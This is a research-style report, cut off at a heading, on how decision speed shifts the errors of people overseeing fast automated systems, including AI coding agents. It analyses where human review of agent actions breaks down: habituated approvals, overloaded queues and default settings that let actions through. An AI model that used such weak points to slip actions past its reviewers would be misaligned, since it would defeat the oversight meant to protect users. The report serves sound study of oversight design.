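# How decision tempo shifts human risk tolerance when overseeing fast automated systems

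## What tempo and risk tolerance mean for a person overseeing a machine

In human oversight of an automated system, a person watches what the system does and steps in when it is about to cause harm. Armed forces use it for air-defence missiles, trading firms for software that places orders, and social media companies for automatic moderation. Software developers now use it for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out a task in many steps with little instruction. All of these systems can act faster than a person can think, and the overseer often has only seconds to decide. This time pressure may change how much harm the overseer will tolerate, or it may change only how much harm they notice, and an observer would find it hard to tell which.

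A reviewer is watching an AI agent tidy up a company's files. A command to delete a folder named "old_backup" appears on her screen, and she has five seconds to allow it or stop it. The folder may be junk, or it may hold the only copy of the customer records. She is the *overseer*, the person with the power to allow or stop what the machine is about to do. Her five seconds are the *decision window*, which opens when she can first judge the action and closes when nobody can stop it any more. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes this as the stage at which oversight can matter most, because the output has not yet taken effect.

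If she lets the command run and the records are lost, she has *wrongly allowed* an action. If she blocks it and the folder was junk, she has *wrongly stopped* one, which causes some delay. Her *risk tolerance* is how much expected harm (the size of the harm weighted by its likelihood) she accepts to let the agent keep working.

### Threshold and sensitivity

The reviewer rarely knows whether a command is harmful, so she relies on hints such as the folder's name, its size, and whether anyone mentioned it when setting the task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as gathering such cues until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in. The amount of evidence she needs is her *threshold*. If it is low, she stops the command because the word "backup" bothers her, but if it is high, she stops it only if she also sees a file of customer names inside.

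*Sensitivity* is how well she can tell harmful commands from harmless ones, wherever she has set her threshold. A database engineer will usually have more of it than a newcomer, but either can be strict or lax. The distinction between sensitivity and threshold comes from signal detection theory, the study, in psychology and engineering, of how to pick out faint signals from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs. The paper calls the position of the threshold response bias, meaning the tendency to report an error, given the evidence the person perceives.

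An overseer's threshold for stopping a command depends on her risk tolerance, but also on how often she expects harm and how serious each kind of error is. Detection theory has a formula for the best threshold given those last two factors. A reviewer who has watched 500 harmless deletions may raise her threshold because she thinks the next one is probably harmless too. To show that time pressure made her more tolerant of risk, an experimenter has to keep the frequency of harm and the seriousness of errors constant, or ask her how dangerous she thought the command was. If she stops a command at a one-in-ten chance of disaster when she has all day, but allows it at the same chance when rushed, her risk tolerance has increased.

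### The parts of tempo

*Tempo* includes the time the reviewer has for each command, the number of commands that arrive per hour, and the number she has already handled in the session. At five seconds per command, ten commands an hour leave her time to look things up between decisions, while 720 fill the hour completely. She may also give the 700th command a different kind of attention from the first, even if she has just as long to look at it.

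There is decent evidence that time pressure and the number of decisions already made affect judgement differently. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017) tested 80 students who compared 200 pairs of faces, much as a passport officer does. Only 15 pairs showed two different people. The target time per pair fell from ten seconds to two for some students and rose from two to ten for others, so the effect of speed could be separated from that of the number of pairs already done. Tight time targets lowered sensitivity but did not reliably move the threshold. As the students worked through more pairs, their sensitivity held steady, but they grew readier to call two faces the same person. They caught 74% of the mismatches in the first block and 53% in the last, while their accuracy on genuine matches rose from 66% to 81%. A border officer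 whose judgement shifted in this way would admit more impostors and hold up fewer honest travellers.

Fysh and Bindemann found a less clear division when they repeated the work with 60 other students. The threshold drifted with the count again, but it also moved when the target dropped from six seconds to four. Each block had only three or four mismatches per person, which is little data. The students also took about three seconds on average when they had eight, so the longer targets hardly constrained them. Still, *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (2016), by Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, also found the loss of sensitivity at the shortest times.

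Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, found the same pattern with quite different material. They asked 760 people whether news headlines were true, and gave half of them a six-second limit. The limit cut accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%. People became worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but the data showed no clear change in their threshold for calling a headline true. However, six seconds was only a little less than people in a pilot test had typically taken, and each participant judged just 32 headlines, so the result can't be applied to a moderator judging their thousandth post of the day.

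Neither experiment let a backlog build up, but a backlog may be the larger problem with AI agents. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a main cause of failed oversight is that the systems produce more output than people can review, and this problem grows with the number of agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person overseeing an agent is usually also its user, who has her own work to finish while the agent's steps pile up.

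When work waits in a long queue, reviewers can appear to slow down while spending less time on each review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. The median wait between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's record to 13.5 hours in the second half. The number of comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last. Yu and colleagues think the code mostly sat in a queue and then got a shorter look.

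### When the overseer is too slow

If the reviewer does nothing within the five seconds, an *approval default* leaves the folder in place, because the agent can't act until a person agrees. Under a *veto default*, the agent removes the folder unless a person stops it in time.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the US Navy's Aegis. Each has one mode in which the system identifies threats but a person must order the launch, and another in which it fires automatically at anything that meets set conditions unless a person stops it. An operator who freezes lets an incoming missile through in the first mode, and may let the system shoot down a friendly aircraft in the second.

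Makers of AI agents have mostly started from the approval default. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that on the major platforms, the agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. This protects the files only if the reviewer thinks before agreeing. A reviewer who presses "allow" by reflex lets through nearly everything a veto default would. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore treats an agent with pro forma approvals as more autonomous than its settings indicate. The process behind such reflexes is usually called *habituation*, the weakening of a person's response to a recurring prompt.

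A third arrangement takes most decisions away from the person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check in the company's coding agent that lets safe commands run and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Passing a case from the machine to a person in this way is called *escalation*. It lowers the arrival rate, and the cases the person does see are no longer typical.

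### Four explanations for the same harm

Suppose more harmful commands get through when commands come faster. The reviewer may be accepting more risk, or she may be noticing less. She may also be running out of time, so that the system's default determines the outcome, or she may be applying a risk tolerance that designers, managers or rules had already set.

Counting the harmful commands that a hurried reviewer allows cannot show whether she has become more tolerant of risk or worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 commands are harmful. With ample time, the reviewer stops 80 of the harmful commands and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. In a hurry, she stops only 50 of the harmful ones and allows the other 50. If she has raised her threshold for stopping a command but can still tell the two kinds apart as well as before, she will wrongly stop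 only about 15 harmless commands. If she is as cautious as before but worse at telling them apart, she will wrongly stop about 300.

Studies need to record both missed dangers and false alarms, but they often record only one. When Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% of whom stopped it, it published no matching count of harmless commands that testers refused. The low figure is alarming whatever the cause, but it doesn't show whether testers needed more evidence before stopping a command or were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. Overall accuracy can't replace the two counts. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in word puzzles, and gave some of them recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ measurably between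 the groups, but the people with recommendations declared a theme present on less evidence, so their errors were of a different kind. This happened without time pressure, so an experiment on speed also has to keep the interface the same.

The effect of the default is harder to detect. Under a veto default, where actions go ahead unless the reviewer stops them, a slow reviewer and one who accepts more risk both wrongly allow more actions and wrongly stop fewer. Logging silence separately from decisions to allow helps distinguish the two. A stronger test is to keep the five-second window but switch the default, so that actions are blocked unless the reviewer allows them. A reviewer who has come to accept more risk will keep pressing "allow". If actions had been going through because the reviewer ran out of time, fewer harmful commands will now get through and harmless ones will stall.

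An overseer may be acting on a risk tolerance that someone else set. Gaube and colleagues distinguish interventions that policy lays down in advance from those that an overseer works out on the spot. In a military case described by Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default way to fight with Patriot. After the system shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, critics of the training complained that it taught rote drills instead of judgment. An operator trained that way may not have weighed anything at the time. Researchers can test this by changing the rule while the tempo stays the same, then changing the tempo while the rule stays the same. If the errors follow the rule alone, the tolerance belongs to whoever wrote it. But people often write a permissive rule because they expect decisions to come fast, in which case speed has still shifted the tolerance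 of the planner who wrote the rule, perhaps years earlier.

Real behaviour mixes these explanations. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI tools, participants who were short of time put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had done it. Some deliberately checked less because little was at stake, which is accepting risk. Others did not notice at the time that they were checking less, which is closer to seeing less. These findings rely on participants' own accounts, and people can't reliably report what they missed.

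Records of behaviour have the opposite weakness, because they show what reviewers approved but not whether they were right to approve it. Yu and colleagues saw approvals rise as comments fell, and considered justified trust, workload and habituation as causes. They lean towards habituation but had no direct measure of the code's quality, and if the agents' code had improved, much of the extra approval would have been correct. Planting known errors would show whether reviewers still catch mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends giving reviewers proposals that contain a material mistake but are blocked from taking effect, and tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject. The test also needs proposals known to be harmless, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them.

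### Which harm, and to whom

What the two errors cost, and how long the overseer has, differ a good deal from one field to another.

| Field | What the machine does | Harm if wrongly allowed | Harm if wrongly stopped | Usual decision window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | Identifies aircraft and missiles, fires interceptors | A friendly or civilian aircraft shot down | An incoming missile hits the people under protection | Seconds |
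| Trading | Places and cancels orders | Heavy losses, distorted prices for others | Missed trades, a position left exposed | Far too short for single orders; seconds to minutes to halt the program |
| Content moderation | Removes posts | A lawful post lost, such as a warning or a plea for help | A threat or abuse left online | Seconds to a few minutes per post |
| AI agents | Runs commands, edits files, sends data | Deleted or leaked data | Delayed work, a needed repair not made | No fixed limit if the agent waits; otherwise seconds or less |

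The windows for trading and moderation are rough and vary between firms. For air defence, ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* puts both Patriot and Aegis engagements in seconds, and the time from detection to impact in one Patriot shootdown at under ten seconds. ARI is an advocacy group that wants a five-second minimum before most lethal engagements, so it has a stake in these figures. It would exempt systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells, some of which act within milliseconds and leave no time for a person to intervene.

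Risk tolerance here covers only the harm done by machine actions that go ahead. A person can become more tolerant of that harm because the harm from stopping the machine has come to look worse. With trading programs and AI agents, a wrong stop usually wastes money or time, so it is natural to call an overseer who stops the machine more often cautious. That label doesn't fit air defence, where an officer who halts more launches spares aircrews but exposes people on the ground, and either mistake can kill. In content moderation, the kind of harm a tolerant overseer allows can depend on the software's settings. The overseer may let the machine silence people who did nothing wrong if it removes posts, or let a threat reach its target if it publishes whatever it judges acceptable.

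## What theory predicts when decisions come faster

A reviewer who wants to keep the total damage low should stop a command when the chance that it is harmful, multiplied by the damage from wrongly allowing it, exceeds the chance that it is harmless, multiplied by the damage from wrongly stopping it. Signal detection theory converts this comparison into a threshold for evidence, which we can use to work out how speed alone should affect her decisions.

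### The best threshold

By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the comparison above comes to this. Stop the command if

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of wrongly stopping / cost of wrongly allowing)

where p is the share of all commands that are harmful. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the same hints appear with a harmful command than with a harmless one. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) has a fuller version, which also puts a value on correct decisions.

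Suppose that 1% of commands are harmful, that wrongly allowing one causes a loss of 200, and that wrongly stopping one causes a loss of 1. The threshold likelihood ratio is then 99 × 1/200, or about 0.5. If the word "backup" appears in 20% of harmful deletions and 10% of harmless ones, seeing it gives a likelihood ratio of 2, so the reviewer should stop the command. The chance of harm is still only about 2%, so she will be wrong 49 times out of 50, but those 49 stops lose 49 in total, while the one correct stop prevents a loss of 200. In fact, she should stop any command with more than a 0.5% chance of harm, including one she knows nothing about, which has a 1% chance.

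The threshold depends on a wrong stop having some downside. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that without one, a checker could catch every error by rejecting everything.

How many commands she stops also depends on her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). The theory treats the strength of the evidence as a number that follows one bell curve for harmless commands and another, higher up the scale, for harmful ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. Course slides from NYU derive the best cut-off, measured from the harmless peak, as d′/2 + ln(threshold)/d′. With d′ = 2, that is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The best reviewer stops every command above this point, which is about 91% of harmful commands and 26% of harmless ones.

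If haste cuts d′ to 1 and changes nothing else, the best cut-off falls to −0.20, and the reviewer should stop 89% of harmful commands and 58% of harmless ones. A hurried reviewer who is as averse to harm as before should therefore block more commands, because she can no longer recognise many of the harmless ones she would otherwise have cleared.

She will probably want to block less if others are waiting for her. If each wrong stop also holds up a queue, raising its penalty from 1 to 5, the threshold rises to about 2.5. With d′ still at 1, she should stop only 34% of harmful commands and 8% of harmless ones. She now allows the deletion of "old_backup", because its likelihood ratio of 2 is below the threshold. She accepts up to a 2.4% chance of harm, up from 0.5%, even though she considers losing the records just as bad as before.

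A record of her decisions could not show whether the cost of delay, her tolerance for risk or her expectations had changed. The formula contains only the ratio of the two costs, so she would behave in the same way if a wrong stop still cost 1 but she now counted a lost database as 40 instead of 200. She would also do so if the costs were unchanged but she believed that about one command in 500 was harmful, instead of one in 100.

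The loss from delaying a harmless command also determines which kind of error haste produces. When a wrong stop carries a loss of 5, an unhurried reviewer with d′ = 2 should stop 71% of harmful commands and 7% of harmless ones. Cutting d′ to 1 then more than doubles the harm that gets through but barely changes the number of wrong stops. When the loss is 1, the same drop in d′ mostly adds wrong stops. A reviewer who can't tell harmful commands from harmless ones has no evidence to act on, so she should stop everything if the loss from a wrong stop is small and allow everything if it is large.

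*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates a moved threshold with breast cancer screening. If radiologists act on a 2% chance of cancer instead of 5%, they might find 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80, but they would also raise false alarms for 50 of every 100 healthy women instead of 20. Their ability to read the images stays the same. *Removable Defects* (2026), which applies the same kind of rule to a machine choosing between acting and escalating, describes the threshold as "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant".

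People follow the formula only loosely. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) reports that people in detection experiments do not easily adapt their cut-off when the payoffs change. A reviewer whose d′ has dropped to 1 may keep stopping 26% of harmless commands, as she did when she had time. She will then catch 64% of the harmful ones, compared with 89% if she adjusted her cut-off fully.

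### How evidence builds up before a deadline

Signal detection theory takes d′ as given. Evidence accumulation models describe how a person reaches a decision over time, so they can help explain why d′ falls when people hurry. In the best known of these, the drift diffusion model, the reviewer keeps a running balance of evidence and acts when it reaches one of two bounds, "allow" or "stop". Each hint pushes the balance towards one of the bounds. Hints are unreliable, so the balance wanders, but on average it drifts towards the right answer, and it drifts faster when the case is clear.

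A bound is the amount of evidence she wants before giving either answer, so it differs from her threshold for stopping a command. Bringing both bounds closer makes her quicker both to stop commands and to allow them. In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) write that time limits may lower the threshold of information at which people decide. Their threshold is a bound, so lowering it means that people settle for less evidence, which need not make them more permissive.

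In an invented example, the balance drifts one unit in the right direction every ten seconds, and noise scatters it by about one unit over the same time. If the bounds are two units apart and the balance starts midway between them, the reviewer decides correctly 88% of the time and takes 7.6 seconds on average. If the bounds are one unit apart, she is right 73% of the time and takes an average of 2.3 seconds.

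Whether close or wide bounds are better depends on how much her time is worth. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) measures performance by the rate of correct decisions, which is the share that are correct divided by the sum of the decision time and the wait for the next case. If a new command appears two seconds after each decision, the close bounds give about ten correct decisions a minute and the wide ones five or six. If commands come a minute apart, the wide bounds do slightly better. A reviewer whose manager counts correct decisions per hour therefore has good reason to decide on less evidence when work comes quickly. But this measure treats a lost database and a needless pause as equal errors, so it is a poor guide when one does 200 times as much harm as the other.

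Under a deadline, a reviewer may set her bounds closer together from the start, or she may let them close in as time runs out, until a slight lean is enough for her to act. Researchers call the second pattern collapsing bounds. Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, cite much research showing that time pressure narrows the bounds without changing the drift, but say that the evidence on collapse is still disputed. An overseer whose bounds collapse always answers in time, though her last-second answers are the least reliable. If her bounds stay fixed, the window sometimes closes before she has decided, and the default takes effect.

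Some tasks require an answer at a fixed moment, which *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) calls interrogation, as opposed to free response. The person then gives whichever answer the evidence so far favours. In the model in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010), evidence grows in proportion to time and noise grows with the square root of time, so sensitivity (d′) also grows with the square root. Cutting thinking time to a quarter would therefore halve d′, for example from 2 to 1.

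Shortening the decision window may cut the time for deciding by a larger proportion than it cuts the window itself. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* divides response time into taking in the material, deciding, and carrying out the response. If a reviewer has five seconds and spends two of them reading the command and pressing the button, she has three seconds to decide. A window of 2.75 seconds leaves her 0.75 seconds, a quarter of what she had.

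### A head start for "allow"

The balance need not start in the middle. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands may start nearer to "allow", so that it takes less evidence to get her there. Chen and Krajbich simulated people with such a lean, setting the bounds two units apart and then one unit apart, and in one version moving the start a quarter of a unit from the middle. Applying those distances to the invented example gives these error rates:

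| Starting point | Distance between bounds | Harmful commands allowed | Harmless commands stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 2 | 12% | 12% |
| Middle | 1 | 27% | 27% |
| Nearer "allow" | 2 | 21% | 6% |
| Nearer "allow" | 1 | 54% | 10% |

Haste increases both errors equally when the reviewer has no lean, but when she leans towards "allow", most of the extra errors are harmful commands that go through, because the same quarter-unit head start covers a larger part of a shorter distance. The last two rows differ only in how much evidence she waits for; the hints are equally informative and her lean is the same. But an analyst who fitted signal detection theory to those rows would conclude that d′ had halved, from about 2.3 to 1.2, while the threshold stayed at a likelihood ratio of a little over 2.

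Some experimental support for this mechanism comes from choices about sharing money. Chen and Krajbich had 102 people choose 200 times between an option that paid themselves more and one that paid a stranger more. Under a two-second limit, generous people became more generous and selfish people more selfish. If people had no starting lean, the model predicts that time pressure would pull both groups towards an even split. The shifts were statistically modest, and participants were not trying to detect anything, so applying the result to approving a machine's actions takes some extrapolation.

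Haste may also change the hints a reviewer collects. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, conclude from earlier research that people under time pressure gather less information, gather it faster and look at fewer features of each option. They may also rely more on prior beliefs, including stereotypes. A hurried reviewer might read the folder's name and never check its size. Haste would then slow the drift as well as narrow the bounds.

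### When reviews form a queue

So far we have assumed a figure for the loss from holding up other work. Queueing theory explains where that loss comes from and why it can rise so suddenly.

A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per item can handle 120 an hour. If 110 arrive, she is busy for 92% of the time, which may look comfortable. But items arrive irregularly, and she can't save up her idle minutes for the next rush. In the formula that Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use, the average wait before a review starts is

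wait = (load / (1 − load)) × variability factor × time per item

In the simplest case, items arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long, so the variability factor is 1. At 110 items an hour, load / (1 − load) is 11, so an item waits 11 × 30 = 330 seconds on average. The average wait would be 30 seconds at 60 items an hour and nearly an hour at 119. Even if every review took exactly 30 seconds, the wait at 110 an hour would be 165 seconds.

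Near full load, a little extra care makes waits much longer. If the reviewer spends 31 seconds on each item instead of 30, the average wait at 110 items an hour rises from 330 to about 556 seconds. At 60 an hour, the same extra second adds only about three seconds to the wait. So the same caution may cause much more delay at the end of a busy afternoon than it did in the morning, even though her instructions haven't changed and the commands are just as dangerous.

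Bartolucci and Vivo derive how a reviewer should respond. She glances at each piece of AI output, forms an estimate of the chance that it contains an error, and examines it only if that estimate exceeds

cost of her time under congestion / (effectiveness of review × cost of an escaped error)

The reviewer looks closely only at drafts above this threshold and lets the rest through unchecked. The threshold rises as the queue gets busier. In one numerical example, risky drafts become more common, which adds to the reviewer's work and makes her time scarcer. The threshold rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so she lets riskier drafts through unchecked just when there are more of them. In the model, she does this to minimise the total loss from errors and delays, without making a mistake or changing her preferences.

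Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, model services that can run further tests before making a diagnosis. Under certain conditions, a longer queue should narrow the range of doubt in which another test is worthwhile. Sometimes the diagnostician should make a diagnosis that contradicts the test results so far. However, laboratory participants in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* responded too weakly to the queue. They stopped testing too early when it was short and too late when it was long, which led to lower accuracy and worse congestion than necessary. A real overseer's threshold may therefore move less with workload than the models predict.

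Above 120 items an hour, the queue grows without limit for as long as the rate lasts. At 150 an hour, an eight-hour shift ends with about 240 items waiting, and something has to give way:

- The reviewer can spend less than 24 seconds on each item, which lowers her sensitivity.
- She can review fewer than 80% of the items and leave the rest to a default or an automated check.
- She can raise her threshold if stopping an item takes longer than allowing it. Suppose that allowing takes 20 seconds and stopping takes 60, because she has to write down a reason. If she stops a quarter of the items, she averages 30 seconds each. If she stops only 8%, she averages about 23 seconds and can keep up.

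More reviewers would also help, but if nobody provides them, she has to choose among these.

When an action has a short decision window, waiting in the queue can make oversight ineffective well before the queue becomes unstable. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, treats an escalation as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which the action can still be reversed. An average wait of 330 seconds is too long for an action that takes effect in five seconds. The framework therefore requires the system to refuse an action by default when no operator can respond in time. This protects the files, but whether an action goes ahead now depends on the staffing level.

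### Predictions that separate the explanations

Suppose a team speeds up the work under a veto default and finds that its reviewer now stops 64% of harmful actions instead of 91%. Several explanations give that figure, but they differ in how many harmless actions she stops. The following rates come from the worked example, with d′ = 2 before the change:

| What has changed | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
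|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unhurried reviewer) | 91% | 26% |
| She notices less (d′ = 1) and wrongly stops as many as before | 64% | 26% |
| Time runs out on 30% of actions, which go ahead | 64% | 18% |
| She requires stronger evidence before stopping | 64% | 5% |

The third row assumes that time runs out equally often on harmful and harmless actions. In accumulation models, it runs out mostly on unclear actions, so a real log would match that row less closely. Telling 18% from 26% takes roughly 400 harmless actions at each speed by the usual statistical standards.

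The last row can reflect a greater tolerance for risk, greater disruption from delays or a belief that harm has become rarer. An experimenter can test for the effect of delays by keeping the five-second window but emptying the queue, so that a stop holds nobody up. If the reviewer goes back to stopping more often, the queue was the cause. Asking her how likely she thought harm was can then distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in risk tolerance.

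If someone else sets an overseer's risk tolerance, it should not change gradually as decisions come faster. An overseer told to stop any deletion outside the temporary folder will stop the same actions with five seconds to decide as with fifty, provided five seconds is enough to apply the rule.

Decision times provide further evidence. If an overseer starts with a lean towards "allow", her fastest decisions should favour "allow" the most, and her slower ones less so. If her bounds collapse, meaning she requires less evidence as the deadline nears, her decisions just before the deadline should be less accurate than her earlier ones. To detect either pattern, a log must record how long each decision took as well as whether she chose "allow" or "stop".

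### Where the models may fail

The formula needs known costs, which overseers rarely have. Nobody can say in advance that a lost database is exactly as bad as 200 delays. Researchers can work backwards from decisions to the cost ratio they imply, as *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) proposes for people who label social media posts. But this calculation relies on evidence that forms two overlapping curves, and the paper warns that it gives the wrong threshold if the evidence forms three clusters.

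The share of harmful actions may not stay at 1% either, especially when software flags some actions before the reviewer sees them. Suppose an automated check flags 80% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, and the reviewer's own evidence is independent of it. About 7% of the flagged actions are then harmful, and about 0.2% of the others. With the original costs, her threshold should be a likelihood ratio of 0.06 for flagged actions and 2.2 for the rest. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) therefore gives the ideal user of such a system two thresholds. An analyst who fits only one can mistake a change in how often the software raises flags for a change in the reviewer.

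The examples also assume a single reviewer who performs equally well all day. In a team, one person's caution lengthens everyone's queue, and members may disagree about how serious a mistake is. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates an overseer whose reliability falls as escalations pile up.

A more basic objection is that probabilities and costs may not be separable. *Stochastic representation decision theory* (Ferro and Sornette, 2020) proposes a model in which the two interact while a person is deciding, and the size of a possible loss distorts how likely it seems. The model predicts that time pressure can reverse a preference between two gambles even when the gambles themselves stay the same. If that is right, no fixed ratio of costs will describe a reviewer both when she is hurried and when she is not, and speed could directly change her taste for risk.

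## Experiments on risky choices made in a hurry

Psychologists and economists mostly study how hurry affects risk taking by using gambles that involve no machine. In a typical trial, a person can accept a certain loss of €4 or take a 50% chance of losing €10. Unlike the reviewer of an AI agent, the person doesn't have to judge the danger from hints, because the amounts and odds are on the screen. This makes it easier to test whether hurry changes people's risk tolerance or only what they notice.

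Her choice is much like the reviewer's. Blocking a command brings a small but certain delay, while allowing it usually does no harm and occasionally does a lot. If she gambles, she tolerates a larger loss on average (€5) to avoid a certain loss of €4. If the certain loss were €5, both options would be equally bad on average, and her choice would show only whether she minds uncertainty. Many experiments include such evenly matched choices, which test risk tolerance less directly.

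### Forty years of conflicting results

*How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) combined 213 results from 83 papers, with 65,574 participants. According to the journal's abstract, people took less risk under time pressure in 61.5% of the results and more in 38.5%. Consumer Researcher's summary for a wider audience, which has the same title, reverses the two percentages. Neither version settles whether time pressure makes people take more or less risk overall, because counting results by direction gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one.

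Belli and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between studies to how the experiments were designed. Studies that compare a time limit with no limit find more risk taking than studies that compare a tight limit with a looser one. Consumer Researcher explains that people who go from a loose limit to a tight one rely more on negative information, so they avoid risk. Time pressure also leads to less risk taking when people read the odds than when they learn them by trial and error, and to less when they face losses than when they face gains.

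These patterns give no clear prediction for someone overseeing an AI agent. Hurry should make her take more risks because she learns mainly from experience how often commands do harm, but it should also make her more cautious because she could cause a loss.

In the first experiment of *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions* (Wegier and Spaniol, 2015), 40 students read the odds and then chose between a certain amount and a gamble. Time limits based on each student's speed in practice cut the average response time from 4.6 seconds to 2.7. The students gambled on 38% of the loss trials without time pressure and 32% with it. In the second experiment, 49 other people learned the odds by sampling the outcomes, and time pressure had no measurable effect on their risk taking. However, with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

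Experience has another drawback for overseers. Wegier and Spaniol cite earlier research in which people who learned from experience gave rare events too little weight. A reviewer who has never seen a deletion go wrong may underestimate the danger even with plenty of time to decide.

### Hurry compared with what?

Two research groups that looked closely at losses reached opposite conclusions. In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011) gave 176 students either four seconds or a minute for each choice. When a certain loss and a gamble were equally bad on average, the hurried students chose the certain loss 60% of the time, compared with 47% for students who had a minute. For gains, both sets of students chose the certain option a little over 70% of the time. The published version, *Tempus fugit* (2013), reports the same pattern across two experiments.

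*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) found that hurried people gambled more on losses. The paper reports four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Some participants had at most seven seconds to choose, while others had to wait seven or twenty seconds before answering. In the pooled data, hurried people gambled on 53% of the losses, compared with 46% for people who had waited. The difference went in the same direction in all four experiments. Hurried people gambled less on gains, at 61% compared with 67%, but one experiment showed no difference.

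The different comparison groups make these two sets of results easier to reconcile. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann compared people in a hurry with people who had ample time, whereas most of Kirchler's experiments compared them with people who had to wait before answering. Only Kirchler's last experiment, with 606 Austrian students, also had a group who could answer whenever they liked.

| Experiment | Hurried group | Comparison group | Gambled on losses when hurried | Gambled on losses in comparison group |
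|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann, evenly matched choices | 4 seconds | 60 seconds | 40% | 53% |
| Wegier and Spaniol, odds in writing | Limit based on practice | Little or no time pressure | 32% | 38% |
| Kirchler and colleagues, all four experiments | 7 seconds | Enforced wait of 7 or 20 seconds | 53% | 46% |
| Kirchler and colleagues, last experiment | 7 seconds | No limit and no wait | 45% | 45% |
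| Kirchler and colleagues, last experiment | 7 seconds | Enforced wait of 20 seconds | 45% | 40% |

In that last experiment, waiting made people more cautious about losses, while hurrying had no effect. Without the third group, researchers might have concluded from the data that hurry makes people reckless.

The seven-second limit may have been too long to change much. Students in the Amsterdam experiment by Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann had a minute for each choice but typically answered in just under six seconds. A separate test in Kirchler's last experiment also suggests that the wait had more effect than the limit. In this test, people choose between two bowls of jelly beans, and they tend to pick the larger one when they go by intuition. Among the hurried people, 34% chose the larger bowl, compared with 28% of those with no constraint and 18% of those who had to wait. Only the drop after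 the wait was clearly more than chance.

Waiting also had a modest effect on choices about losses. We can calculate from Kirchler's pooled estimates that people who were hurried treated a 50% chance of losing 100 as about as bad as a certain loss of 41, compared with 44 for those who had waited. Someone who cared only about the average outcome would put the figure at 50. Waiting therefore brought people a little closer to 50, but they were still willing to gamble to avoid a certain loss.

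For gains, people gambled 64% of the time without any constraint, about 59% after a wait and 60% in a hurry, so waiting did not have the opposite effect to hurrying.

An explanation based on comparison groups doesn't fit all the other experiments. *Time pressure reverses risk preferences* (2015) argues that hurried people look at the most extreme outcome, so they seek risk with gains and avoid it with losses. That agrees with Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann on losses. By contrast, Couto, van Maanen and Lebreton (2020), in *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*, found that people told to be fast gambled more on losses and less on gains. But in the slow condition they asked people to be "as thoughtful as possible", which may have worked more like an enforced wait than like unconstrained time.

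*How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results that are harder to explain in this way. It compared a one-second limit with no time pressure. A participant might start with 60 yuan and choose between a gamble and a certain option, labelled either "Keep 15 yuan" or "Lose 45 yuan". The two labels describe the same result, but people gamble more when the certain option is described as a loss, and time pressure made this difference larger. Eye tracking showed that hurried people also looked at the options fewer times and for less time, so hurry can change what people take in even when all the information is on the screen. The first of the two studies analysed only 26 people, so I would not put much weight on it alone.

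### Mistakes that look like preferences

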